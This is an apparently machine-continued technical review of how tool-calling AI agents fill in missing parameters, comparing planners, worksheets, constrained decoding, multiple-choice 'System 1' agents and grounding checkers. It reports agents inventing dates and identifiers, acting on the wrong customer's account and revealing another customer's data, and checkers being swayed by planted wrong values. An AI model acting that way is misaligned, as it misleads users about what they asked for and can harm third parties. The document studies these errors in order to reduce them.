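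Suppose the model reads "Profit and loss report" and records the period as January to December 2024. The rules derive a valid start date and end date, and the code marks both as having values. The planning problem doesn't record where those values came from. `get_info_api` can't run on a date that already has a value. This condition normally prevents needless questions, but here it stops the pipeline from asking the user for the period, so the pipeline produces a report for a year the user never mentioned.

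If the model instead overlooks "March to May 2023" in the request, the planner will needlessly ask for the dates. So with a formal representation, both errors depend mainly on how accurately the model records the request.

With GPT-4, the values were right on 115 of the 116 incomplete requests with one goal, and with GPT-3.5 on 109. On the 36 incomplete requests with several goals, they were right on 31 with GPT-4 and on 26 with GPT-3.5. The paper doesn't distinguish invented values from misread or overlooked ones, but the lower accuracy on requests with several goals is a concern because real requests are often longer and messier than these.

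The prompt contains some bad examples. One turns "$15.90" into 15.99. In another, a user asks to speak with someone who can answer their questions, and the model is supposed to record the topic as "questions". That word comes from the user, so it isn't invented, but the representative learns nothing from it. Because the topic now has a value, the planner won't ask what the questions are about.

Later papers describe the same problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining language models with formal solvers, lists mistranslating the problem into the solver's language as one of three systematic failures of current agents. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model call extracts what the user wants and fixed rules compare it with the live state of the system. The rules always give the same result for the same input, but the paper notes that the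 extraction is not guaranteed to be accurate.

Developers can reduce the risk by making the model choose from values that a program has already found, or by checking each value's source before the call runs. Agarwal and colleagues' pipeline does neither for dates.

### Newer systems with a similar design

Other researchers have also divided the work between a language model and a program. In *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (2025), a language model turns the user's message into logical facts, an ASP solver checks them for inconsistencies and missing information, and another language model writes the reply. In *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025), Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues combine a language model with a planner for office tasks at JPMorganChase. The model writes JSON, a common data format, and a program converts it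 to PDDL. They chose JSON because it is easier for models to write and because PDDL cannot represent things like file paths and email addresses.

Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Forethought*, tested a similar design with much newer models. They trained five small language models to do narrow jobs such as splitting a request into tasks and choosing a tool. A program controls the order of the steps and checks each step's output. To fill a parameter, it looks first in the current conversation turn and then in a record of earlier results. If it finds nothing, it tries to get the value with another tool. If that fails too, it reports the parameter as missing and skips the task, so it never makes a call with a parameter unfilled.

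The checks turned out to matter a lot. The table shows average scores on two customer service tests and the Berkeley leaderboard.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| With the small models but no checks | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| With the small models and checks | 77.7 | 82.4 |

Without the checks, dividing up the work made GPT-OSS-120B perform worse than it did on its own, because a mistake in one step passed unnoticed into the next. Bhat and colleagues removed several things at once, including the checks, the search for missing values and the recovery from errors, so it isn't clear which helped most. Each score also comes from a single run.

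Bhat and colleagues used only the base conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard, in which the user supplies everything, so this isn't a replication of the Intuit result. Haiku's score on these conversations rose from 62.0 to 73.0 in one version of the leaderboard and fell from 42.0 to 41.5 in another. The scores suggest that a strict rule about missing parameters needn't hurt performance on complete requests, but they don't measure how often the system invents a value when one is missing.

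The system can still invent values in two places. One of the small models proposes values for missing parameters, and it was wrong on 7% of 114 test examples. The main language model writes the final response after reading a record of what the other components did, but nothing forces it to follow that record. Bhat and colleagues didn't measure how often the response departs from the record.

### Deciding parameter by parameter

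Zhang and colleagues' Reverse Chain gets some of the benefits of a planner without a formal language. It starts with the tool that completes the task and works backwards. Asked to book a room for Jack, the model first picks the booking tool. It is then given that tool's parameters and a list of the other available tools, and for each parameter it returns a value from the request, the name of a tool that could supply one, or "None". The program repeats the process for the parameters of any tool the model names, and asks the user for any value marked "None".

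With Reverse Chain, GPT-3.5 got 92.1% of 1,550 tasks right, each of which needed several connected tools. It got 69.0% right when it wrote the whole plan at once, and 87.2% when it also had worked examples and reasoned step by step. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 89% of a sample, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

A variant of the method shows how easily a model can be led into filling a gap. The model was first given only the request and had to extract a value or answer "None". It was shown the tools that could look the value up only after it answered "None". Accuracy fell to 38.7%. For example, when the model needed Jack's employee number, it often just wrote "Jack". It did much better when it was shown, along with the request, a tool that converts names into numbers. Developers should therefore offer the model all the legitimate ways to fill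 a parameter at once, including the option to leave it empty.

Filling the parameters one at a time also reduced accuracy, to 74.2%, partly because the model could no longer distinguish similar parameters. Given a request for a flight from London to Los Angeles, it entered London as both the departure point and the destination.

These results cover only two of the three options. The tasks don't test missing values, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model answers "None" when it should. The model could also invent a value at this point, and the program would accept it, just as Agarwal and colleagues' planner would.

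*SimXAI* (2026) is a system for conversations about how AI models reach their decisions. If a call isn't valid, the system identifies the missing values and searches the earlier conversation for them. It asks the user only if that search fails. The search could recover a value that was given earlier but that the model left out of the call.

### Worksheets that keep track of what is filled

A developer can also write a form for each task and let a program track which fields are filled. This is the old slot-filling approach, but a language model now reads the user's messages, so people can answer in any order and change their minds.

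In *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) call their forms worksheets. After each message, the language model writes updates to the fields. A program then decides what to do next by following a fixed routine, and the language model puts the decision into words. The routine is to answer any question the user asked, confirm new values where necessary, carry out any task whose fields are complete, and otherwise ask for the first required field that is still empty.

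For each field, the developer can specify when to ask:

- If a field is required, the task can't go ahead without it.
- If it isn't required, the agent asks once but lets the user skip the question.
- If the developer marks it "Don't Ask", the agent records the value if the user offers it and never asks. A restaurant might do this with seating preferences.
- A field can also depend on another. The agent might ask for a visa number only if the user is an international student.

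An ordinary schema leaves the model to guess whether an optional parameter is worth a question, and these settings remove that guess.

Joshi and colleagues tested the system with 62 people, each of whom used either Genie or GPT-4 Turbo calling the tools directly. The table shows how often users completed their task.

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo alone | GPT-4 Turbo with Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a restaurant | 54.5% | 91.6% |
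| Submitting a support ticket | 0% | 80.0% |
| Enrolling in courses | 10.0% | 80.0% |

Unlike most of the tests so far, this one involved real users, but each figure is based on only about ten conversations. GPT-4 Turbo on its own made up information in 16 of its 31 conversations. It also submitted forms too early and skipped confirmations it was supposed to ask for. Genie's program prevents early submission because it won't carry out a task while a required field is empty.

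Keeping a record also helped in longer conversations. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in choosing what to do next fell by about 43% over a conversation, while Genie's fell by about 8%. Genie gives the model the filled-in fields and only the latest part of the conversation, so the model doesn't have to find an old value in a long transcript. This should reduce needless questions about things the user has already said, but the study didn't count those questions.

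Like the Intuit pipeline, Genie depends on the language model to update the fields and queries correctly. The model did so 94% of the time for restaurants and courses, and 86% of the time for support tickets, which had the most worksheets. To catch mistakes, the agent tells users how it understood their question and asks for confirmation before any action that changes something. Users can then correct a wrong value, but they also have to answer an extra question when everything is right. That question is worth asking before enrolling someone in a course, but perhaps not before giving a weather report.

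Required fields can also cause errors. On support tickets, 21% of the errors occurred because the user refused to give a required piece of information and the agent couldn't continue. A more flexible agent might have submitted the ticket without it.

### Flows, and what forms can't catch

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, sold by the company Rasa. A developer writes each task as a short list of steps called a flow. The flow for transferring money collects a recipient and an amount, then starts the transfer. When a user writes "I want to transfer $55 to John", the language model produces commands that start the flow and set both values, so the program has nothing left to collect. If the user writes only "I want to transfer money", the program asks who should receive it and then how much to send.

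A developer can also force a question by marking a step "ask before filling". In the example flow, the final confirmation is marked this way, so the agent always checks with the user before it sends money, however confident the model is.

Rasa's system passed 68 of 71 test conversations, while an older Rasa system that sorts each message into one of a fixed list of categories passed 34. Both systems took similar effort to build. Bocklisch and colleagues didn't compare their system with a language model that calls tools directly, so the result doesn't show that flows reduce either error in current agents. They also wrote the test conversations themselves and used them to guide their work on both systems.

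All of these systems are better at finding missing information than at finding ambiguity. A program can easily detect an empty start date, but it can't detect that "last quarter" was ambiguous, because the model has already chosen an interpretation and filled in the dates before the program runs. Rasa's system partly deals with this by giving the model a command for unclear requests. If a user of a banking assistant types only "card", the model can list the tasks that might fit, and the program asks the user whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel the card. But the model still has to detect that the message is unclear, and the command covers only the choice of task, not the values for that task.

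## What if the model chooses values instead of writing them?

Most of the systems in the previous section can still let invented values through, because a language model writes the values and the program accepts whatever it writes. If the model instead has to pick each value from a list that a program has drawn from the request, it can't make one up. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) describes agents built this way. None of their 10,888 calls contained an invented value, compared with 5.5% to 19.7% of the calls written by ordinary local language models. The agents can still pick the wrong item, however. The paper's scoring also makes the language models look worse on incomplete requests than they probably are.

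### What constrained decoding does

A more common safeguard is constrained decoding, which controls the form of a call but usually not its values. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every piece of text it could write next. A separate program sets the probability of any piece that would break a set of rules to zero, and the next piece is chosen from the rest. Developers can generate the rules automatically from a description of the tool.

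For the profit and loss tool, the rules can guarantee that the model writes `start_date` and not `startdate`, and that a date follows. But 01/01/2024 and 03/01/2023 are both valid dates, so the rules allow either one, regardless of what the user said.

A low hallucination rate can miss invented values. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) trained a small model to call tools and tested it on 400 new requests. When they restricted it to real tool names and parameter names, its rate of "parameter hallucination" fell from 3.8% to 0.0%, but its calls still exactly matched the reference on only 38.5% of requests. The hallucination metric counts only parameter names that are absent from the schema, so a call with a year the user never mentioned would count as free of hallucination if it used a valid parameter name, such as `start_date`.

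Constraints do improve accuracy when names are the main problem. Maninger and colleagues asked models to write requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar without giving them the documentation. Constrained decoding eliminated illegal addresses and parameters and more than doubled average correctness. The constraints supplied names that the models lacked. The HobbyLM model already had the schemas in its prompt, which may be why it gained nothing.

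*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives an example of an error that the constraint doesn't prevent. A user says "Set the air conditioner to cool mode", and the model sets the fan to HIGH and the temperature to 24. Both are legal settings, so the constraint allows them. The reference answer sets the fan to MID and gives no temperature.

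A constraint that makes every field required can even force a model to invent a value. OpenAI's strict mode for structured output had this rule when it launched in 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time.

In deployment, Ganesan and colleagues go further by starting the model's reply with the bracket that opens a tool call whenever tools are available, so the model has no chance to ask a question.

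Restricting a small model to a list of allowed answers can make it more likely to choose a tool, even when the list includes "None". In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean, each with a list of ten tools. For half the requests, no tool was suitable and the right answer was "None". The smallest model, answering in one line in English, correctly declined 59% of the time when it could write anything, but only 35.5% of the time when it could write only a tool name or "None". The same restriction raised its rate of correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43%.

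### How the multiple-choice method works

Tzanis and Klontzas use a different kind of model for these choices. A decision model reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It writes no text. The agent and an ordinary program, which the paper calls the compiler, ask it a series of questions:

1. Which tool fits the request? The options are all the available tools and "none of these". If the top two are within 0.3 of each other, the agent also asks which of them has parameters for the values in the request.
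2. Can the chosen tool do what the user wants? The agent declines if the probability of "yes" is below 0.5.
3. Which value should each parameter take? If the schema lists the allowed values, those are the options. Otherwise, the compiler collects candidates, mostly from the request itself, such as numbers, file paths and quoted phrases. It can also convert units, take values listed in the schema, or use the results of earlier steps. "Not specified" is an option too.

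The compiler then settles the answers, starting with the most probable. It sets an optional parameter only if the probability is at least 0.7. If a required parameter has no value, or its best option scores below 0.5, the agent shows the user a fixed prompt containing the parameter's name and the start of its description. Otherwise, it sends the call.

In this example, a user asks "Show me my profit and loss report from 03/01/2023 to 05/31/2023", and the report tool also has an optional output format. The probabilities in this table are made up to show how the thresholds work.

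| Question | Main options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool? | Profit and loss 0.84, expenses 0.10, none of these 0.02 | Profit and loss, with no second question because the gap is over 0.3 |
| Can it do this? | Yes 0.95 | Continue |
| Start date? | 03/01/2023 0.93, 05/31/2023 0.04, not specified 0.03 | 03/01/2023 |
| End date? | 05/31/2023 0.91, 03/01/2023 0.05, not specified 0.04 | 05/31/2023 |
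| Output format? | Not specified 0.88, markdown 0.08, JSON 0.04 | Left out, so the tool uses its default |

If the user writes only "Show me my profit and loss report", the compiler finds no dates to list. The model chooses "Not specified" for both dates, and the agent asks the user for them. The model can't choose January to December 2024 because those dates aren't on the list.

The drawback is that every legitimate inference needs a rule. Tzanis and Klontzas list rules for units, percentages, numbers written as words and several kinds of scientific notation, but none for calendar periods. Without such a rule, an agent given "March to May 2023" would probably ask for dates that the user had already supplied. The language model converted such periods to dates in the planner-based pipeline.

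Another rule could cause a needless question when the user wants a report for a single day. The compiler lets the model use a value only as many times as the user wrote it. A date that appears once can therefore be the start date or the end date, but not both. The rule helps with incomplete requests because it stops the model from filling a gap with a value it has already used.

### The test on biomedical tools

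Tzanis and Klontzas tested the method on 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. They built System 1 agents around six decision models and compared them with nine language models that called the tools directly, each with its reasoning mode on and off. They ran everything on one graphics card because they want hospitals to be able to use such agents without sending patient data elsewhere.

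The 2,126 requests included 1,645 complete ones, 174 that lacked a required value and 307 that no tool could serve. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show the most accurate agent of each kind.

| Measure | Six System 1 agents | 18 language-model settings | pplx-decider-27b (System 1) | Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and out-of-scope requests handled fully correctly | 81.4–93.9 | 61.4–91.3 | 93.9 | 91.3 |
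| Stated values filled correctly | 89.8–97.0 | 56.6–97.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Calls with an invented value | 0 | 5.5–19.7 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Incomplete requests scored as correct | 86.2–93.7 | 0–5.7 | 93.7 | 0 |
| Incomplete requests where the agent invented the missing value | 0 | 0–62.1 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Complete requests left without a call | 1.0–3.3 | 0–36.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Most of the values the models invented were settings the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths and training options. The first row doesn't count these against the models because it covers only values the user stated. The range of 5.5% to 19.7% is also a low estimate. After an independent review of 200 suspect values, Tzanis and Klontzas put the upper limit for the worst model at 27.8%.

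The System 1 agents scored zero on invented values because they can use only values the compiler offers, and any value it offers counts as grounded. The test therefore confirms that the software works as intended, but it couldn't have shown the method inventing a value. The more informative results are how often the agents picked the right value and how often they noticed that one was missing.

The best System 1 agent scored only 2.6 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, the language model its decision model was built from, on complete and out-of-scope requests together. On complete requests alone, the gap was about 1 point. Another decision model, decider-35b-a3b, did slightly worse than the language model it came from. So the method doesn't guarantee better accuracy, which depends heavily on the decision model.

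Choosing values isn't necessarily slow, even though an agent asks about 12 questions per request. The second-best System 1 agent took 2.6 seconds per request and the best took 10.1, compared with 4.5 for the most accurate language model.

### How the test scored a clarifying question

The language models' scores on incomplete requests, between 0% and 5.7%, are misleading. To pass, an agent had to call the right tool with all the stated values and leave the missing parameter empty. System 1 agents do this automatically, because the test records their unfinished call along with a list of what is missing. A language model that replied "Which folder are the scans in?" had made no call, so it failed. It could pass only by sending a call without a required value, which a well-behaved model shouldn't do.

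Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that the language models mostly answered without a call, but they don't report how many of those answers were questions. For Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off, the paper's totals imply that about 105 of the 174 answers contained no call. If all 105 were sensible questions, the model handled about 60% of the incomplete requests correctly, not 0%.

That would still be well below the best System 1 agent's 93.7%. The 48 requests on which the model invented the missing value, and the 15 on which it used a value from elsewhere in the request, would still count as errors. The method therefore has a real advantage on incomplete requests, but it is much smaller than it appears from the published scores.

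The language models also received the tools and the request with no instruction about guessing or asking. In other experiments, a few sentences of instruction sometimes made a large difference. The compiler had been improved repeatedly on a separate set of development requests. A fairer comparison would give the language models a prompt developed with similar care and count a relevant question as correct.

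None of the models was a leading cloud model such as Claude or GPT. That is reasonable for a paper about keeping data on site, but the results don't show whether other developers would gain anything by switching.

### Complete requests left without a call

Language models that avoided one error often made the other. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B invented no missing values, but Gemma made no call on 24.3% of the complete requests and Nemotron made none on 36.5%. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off made the opposite error, inventing the missing value in 62.1% of the incomplete requests.

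The System 1 agents may not avoid this trade-off, even though they left only 1.0% to 3.3% of the complete requests without a call. This figure probably omits most of their needless questions, because the test counts an unfinished call as a call. If an agent overlooked a stated value and asked the user for it, that request would not be counted in this row.

The best System 1 agent got 1,552 of the 1,645 complete requests entirely right. It made no call on about 17 of the other 93, so it probably asked needless questions on fewer than 5% of complete requests. The weakest agent made many more mistakes, and the paper doesn't separate that agent's needless questions from its wrong values.

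The complete requests were also unusually explicit. Tzanis and Klontzas wrote most of them to resemble detailed instructions from a researcher, and they scored only values stated in the request, leaving out any that require outside knowledge. Requests for "the previous quarter" or "the usual settings" would give the agents more opportunities to ask needless questions, and the test doesn't show how often the agents would do so.

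### What choosing from a list can't prevent

A value can come from the user's words and still be wrong. Suppose someone writes "I need the profit and loss report by 12/15/2024". The date is a deadline, but the compiler could offer it as the start or end of the reporting period. If the model picks it, the agent fills the gap with a wrong date that looks well sourced because it came from the request.

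Each System 1 agent made this mistake on 2 to 6 of the 174 incomplete requests, filling the missing parameter with a value that belonged elsewhere. The rate is low, but the error may be harder to catch than an invented value because a simple search of the conversation will find the misplaced value. In another 22 calls, an agent used a stated value where the schema required a different format. Tzanis and Klontzas suggest checking each candidate against the schema before offering it, which would catch the format errors but not the misplaced values.

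The rules also leave "not specified" out of the options when a parameter is required and the schema lists its allowed values. Suppose an air conditioner requires a fan speed of LOW, MID or HIGH and the user doesn't mention one. The model has to pick one of the three, and the agent asks the user only if that choice scores below 0.5. Otherwise, the agent sends a speed the user didn't request, and the paper's test for invented values would count it as grounded because the schema lists it. This never happened on the 174 incomplete requests, where every value the agents wrongly filled in appeared somewhere in the request. Adding "not specified" to the options would be an easy fix.

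The agents also had trouble recognizing when a tool does the right job but on the wrong kind of input. They declined nearly all requests for unrelated tasks, but on average only 57% of requests with this kind of mismatch. The language models declined an average of 51% of the mismatched requests with reasoning on and 44% with it off.

### Where free generation did better

The language models filled in values more accurately for several scientific databases, where the System 1 agents lost some of the advantage they had elsewhere. The table shows the average percentage of stated values that each kind of agent filled in correctly.

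| Tools | System 1 agents | Language models, reasoning on | Language models, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image segmentation (nnU-Net) | 93.8 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| 2D image classification | 97.8 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Proteomics | 83.6 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| Chemistry database (ChEMBL) | 89.6 | 93.6 | 91.6 |
| Genomics (AlphaGenome) | 84.5 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Metabolomics | 88.6 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Clinical trials | 82.9 | 95.4 | 88.2 |

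One likely reason is that the right value wasn't always on the list. For names and search terms, the compiler offers phrases of up to three words. "Non-small cell lung cancer" has four, so a user searching for trials on it might not be offered the full term unless they put it in quotation marks, whereas a language model can write it out. The technical settings in imaging requests are mostly numbers, file paths and fixed options, which are much easier for the compiler to extract.

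Selection also requires that the user has written the value somewhere or that a rule can derive it. That is reasonable for a file path or a number of training rounds, but not for the text of an email, because someone who asks an assistant to write to a customer expects it to compose the message. A developer could let a language model write the message and still restrict the recipient and the amount owed to listed candidates, but Tzanis and Klontzas didn't test such a combination.

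## Which checks catch an invented value before the call runs?

Developers who let a model write values freely can still check the finished call before it runs. Checking a value's format or whether a record exists misses most invented dates. Checking whether a value has a source can catch them, but it also tends to reject correct values that the model inferred or took from a default. If the system then asks the user about every rejected value, it will ask needless questions about the correct ones.

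### What each check can detect

Suppose a user writes "Show me my profit and loss report" and the model calls the report tool with 01/01/2024 and 12/31/2024.

A schema check compares the call with the tool's description. Both required fields contain valid dates, so the call passes. Some systems also test whether the values fit together, as the solver did when it rejected a report that ended before it started. This call would pass that test too, because its dates form a possible period.

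An existence check looks the value up in a database. It would have caught "BOND-1", the station identifier that an agent made up in the factory example. It would probably miss an invented date, because it could at most confirm that the company has accounts for 2024, which is likely true.

A grounding check looks for the value's source. The value 2024 does not appear in the user's message, the tool results or the schema, so the call fails the check. The user can also catch the error if the agent shows them the period before running the report.

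| Error in the call | Schema check | Existence check | Grounding check | User sees the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date left out | Caught | Missed | Missed | Probably caught |
| Made-up station "BOND-1" | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught if the user knows the identifiers |
| Made-up period, all of 2024 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A deadline from the user's message used as the end date | Missed | Missed | Missed by a simple search | Caught |
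| The wrong one of two customers with the same name | Missed | Missed | Often missed | Caught only if the agent shows more than the name |

Schema and existence checks take little compute and seldom reject a correct value, so it makes sense to run them first. But Yu and colleagues' audit of failed calls suggests that they miss most invented values, leaving the other checks to catch them.

### When the record exists but is the wrong one

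A user who writes "email Alex about the launch" may have several contacts called Alex. Any of them would pass an existence check. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested gates that stop such calls. Each tool lists the kinds of record it needs, such as a recipient for an email. For each name or description *m* in the request, the gate collects the set *C(m)* of records that could plausibly fit, and treats the name as ambiguous if more than one remains:

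ambiguous(m) = 1 if |C(m)| > 1, otherwise 0

The tool runs only if every record it requires has been narrowed down to one. Otherwise, the agent asks or holds back.

Across 60 tasks and five models, every method chose the right tool every time. Agents acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs without a gate and never did with one, but the gated agents completed fewer tasks because they held back when the request was unclear. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the ambiguous tasks couldn't be completed without asking. But the gate is also designed to keep doubtful candidates in the set, which makes wrong actions less likely but needless questions more likely. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to confuse, so the 24% to 26% isn't an everyday error rate.

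A gate can count only the records that a search returns. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and varied the search result. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, and the older group has up to 36 agents.

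| Search result | Older agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two match, but the search returns only one | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are careful when they see a sign that a second record may exist, but otherwise they act as if there were only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that any agent will act before asking just as often with two records as with one if everything it can read is the same in both cases. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't help, because it then asks more often in both cases. The tool has to reveal the second record or handle it itself.

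Researchers tested ways of doing this on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents. Its lookup tool takes a name and zip code and returns the first matching customer. For 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code, then had 13 older agents handle the requests. The simulated user knew their street address and gave it when asked.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
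|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match, which is the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with part of each street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Requires a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| For comparison, only one customer fits | – | – | 66.0% |

In the fourth row, the lookup returns a message that two customers match and a street address is required. It returns an identifier only when the street the user gives matches one of them. If the user is truthful, this design guarantees the two zeros, so the useful result is that agents completed as many tasks as when there was no second customer. Asking for the street is necessary because nothing else in the request separates the two accounts. Hiding part of the address worked less well than the table suggests. Agents often read out both addresses to let the user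 choose, and so named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this was possible.

The street check would also let in anyone who knows the customer's street, so a real shop would still have to verify who is asking.

### Searching for the value in the request

The simplest grounding check searches the user's words for the value. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage checker that does this in its last stage and stops at the first failure.

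1. **Function name.** The name must be on the list of available tools.
2. **Parameters.** Let *P* be the parameters the model filled and *R* the required ones. The share of required parameters present, |R ∩ P| / |R|, must be 1. The call must not contain any parameter that is missing from the schema. If an unknown name is at least 80% similar to an unused real one, the checker treats it as a misspelling to correct.
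3. **Values.** Each value *v* gets a score *h(v)*, and the scores must add up to zero.

The score depends on the kind of value:

- h(v) = 0 if the value appears in the request.
- h(v) = 1 − s/100 if it is text that doesn't appear exactly, where *s* is its similarity to the closest part of the request, from 0 to 100. (The paper divides by 1000, probably a misprint.)
- h(v) = 1 if it is a number that doesn't appear, and the request contains other numbers.
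- The checker skips the value in all other cases.

This check catches the invented 01/01/2024. But it also rejects 03/01/2023 when the user wrote "March to May 2023", because the date doesn't appear in that form and any score above zero is a failure. Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that the checker penalises paraphrases and legitimate inferences. It also searches only the request, so it would reject an employee number that the model had correctly looked up.

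Skipping values causes the opposite problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random password without giving a length, but the tool requires one. The reference answer is 12. Because the request contains no numbers, the checker skips the length and would also accept 3 or 300. It therefore skips numbers in the requests where a model is most likely to have invented them.

The paper's example of a skipped value is a stock symbol inferred from a company's name. But a stock symbol is text, so according to the formula it would get a score and fail.

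### Rules that allow for inference

A language model used as a checker can judge whether an unstated value follows from the conversation, but its instructions may prevent this. The grading prompt in *CAST* tells the checker to reject "obvious" values and typical defaults, flag any argument it is uncertain about, and treat every argument as required. A checker that followed this prompt literally would flag a profit and loss call for leaving out the optional output format.

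Relign, a training method that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, developed, uses a more sensible set of rules:

- If a parameter needs a specific value from the user, such as a product ID or a flight number, and the value isn't in the conversation, it is invented.
- If a parameter can take an inferred value, such as a search keyword or a page number, and the value follows from the conversation, it is acceptable.
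- If the conversation states the value explicitly, it is acceptable.

The rules sort parameters into groups, but the same parameter can belong to either group depending on the request. A start date can be inferred from "the previous quarter" but not from "Show me my profit and loss report". GPT-4o, which applied the rules, had to decide which group fit each request. It seems to have done so fairly well. Human reviewers agreed with it on 45 of 50 calls that it flagged as containing invented values, and on 46 of 50 that it classified as fine.

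Xu and colleagues then used these judgments for training. They let models talk to the user or change tools, and showed them examples in which a value was missing or no tool was suitable. Next, they sampled several actions at each step and had GPT-4o sort them. The models learned to prefer a correct call over a question or a change of tools, and either of those over a call with an invented value or an unsuitable tool. In the table, a reliable success is a completed task whose result doesn't depend on a bad call.

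| Model | Bad calls before | Bad calls after | Reliable successes before | Reliable successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 14.6% | 65.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2% | 17.6% | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% | 18.3% | 62.5% | 69.1% |

These are large gains, but GPT-4o labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to match its judgments. "Bad calls" also include unsuitable tools, repeated calls and formatting errors. The paper doesn't report how often the trained models asked questions about complete requests, so the effect on needless questions is unknown.

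Later work keeps the idea that every value needs a source and makes the sources more explicit. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* requires evidence for each value but exempts text the model is supposed to write, so it doesn't flag the body of every email. *SAP* (2026) builds training conversations in which every argument carries a label for its source, such as the output of an earlier call. If the planned source turns out to be unusable, the label records both that source and its replacement.

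A label that names a value's source has to mean that the source justifies the value, not just that it came first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. An agent might choose 2024 because it saw a list of recent reports, most of them for that year. The list would explain the choice, but it wouldn't show that the user wanted 2024.

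A value can also come from something the user has since changed. If a user writes "March to May" and later "actually, make it June to August", a search of the conversation will still find March. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that records what each statement depends on and whether it still holds. The program accepts a new statement only if everything that statement depends on still holds. In tests on long lists of facts, 35–40% of which had since changed, it raised accuracy on simple questions from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. The researchers didn't test it on tool calls, and a language model still has to recognise when the user has withdrawn something.

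### Why checkers reject correct values

Even without strict instructions, models that check calls are suspicious of values they can't see written down. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, gave seven models one argument at a time and had them judge whether it was right. For each model, they set the threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then measured how much less often it accepted correct values that had a less obvious source:

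gap = share of correct visible values accepted − share of correct values of another kind accepted

| Where the correct value came from | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A default in the schema | 14–51 |
| Earlier text that the checker's input left out | 56–81 |
| No matching text, as with an inferred value | 23–32 |

The missing text is easy to explain, because developers often shorten long tool results to save space. Restoring the full history removed most of that gap. The defaults are more surprising, since the checker could read them in the schema. It was reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of the inferred values, because only 45% of the values with no matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones.

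Ma and colleagues improved the results by adding another model that reads the whole history without seeing the proposed value, then writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. The checker compares this answer with the proposed value. In a test where the checker couldn't see the source of the correct value but could see a wrong one, this raised AUROC from 0.40–0.49, no better than chance, to at least 0.98.

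The checkers also tend to accept wrong references. When the researchers added passages that merely contained a wrong value, three of the four checkers accepted it in 28 to 49 of 59 cases, while the largest accepted it in only 2. If the added model guesses that the user wants all of 2024, the checker may well approve the same invented dates in the call, so the added model must be able to answer that no source exists.

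### How false alarms become needless questions

Suppose a model makes 100 calls for profit and loss reports. Users spelled out the dates for 60 of them, the model correctly inferred the dates or used a default for 30, and it invented them for 10. A checker catches 9 of the 10 calls with invented dates. It accepts 85% of the correct dates that users spelled out and 50% of those that the model inferred or set by default. That 35-point gap is close to what Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen3.8-27B, which was 36 points for defaults and 32 for values with no matching text.

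| Calls | Number | Flagged | If the system asks about each flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates spelled out by the user | 60 | 9 | 9 needless questions |
| Dates correctly inferred or taken from a default | 30 | 15 | 15 needless questions |
| Invented dates | 10 | 9 | 9 useful questions |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 24 needless, 9 useful |

The checker reduces the number of reports for a period users didn't choose from 10 to one, but users also have to answer 24 needless questions. If a program can first convert phrases such as "the previous quarter" and look up defaults, it might clear 12 of the 15 false alarms in the second row. That would halve the needless questions to 12.

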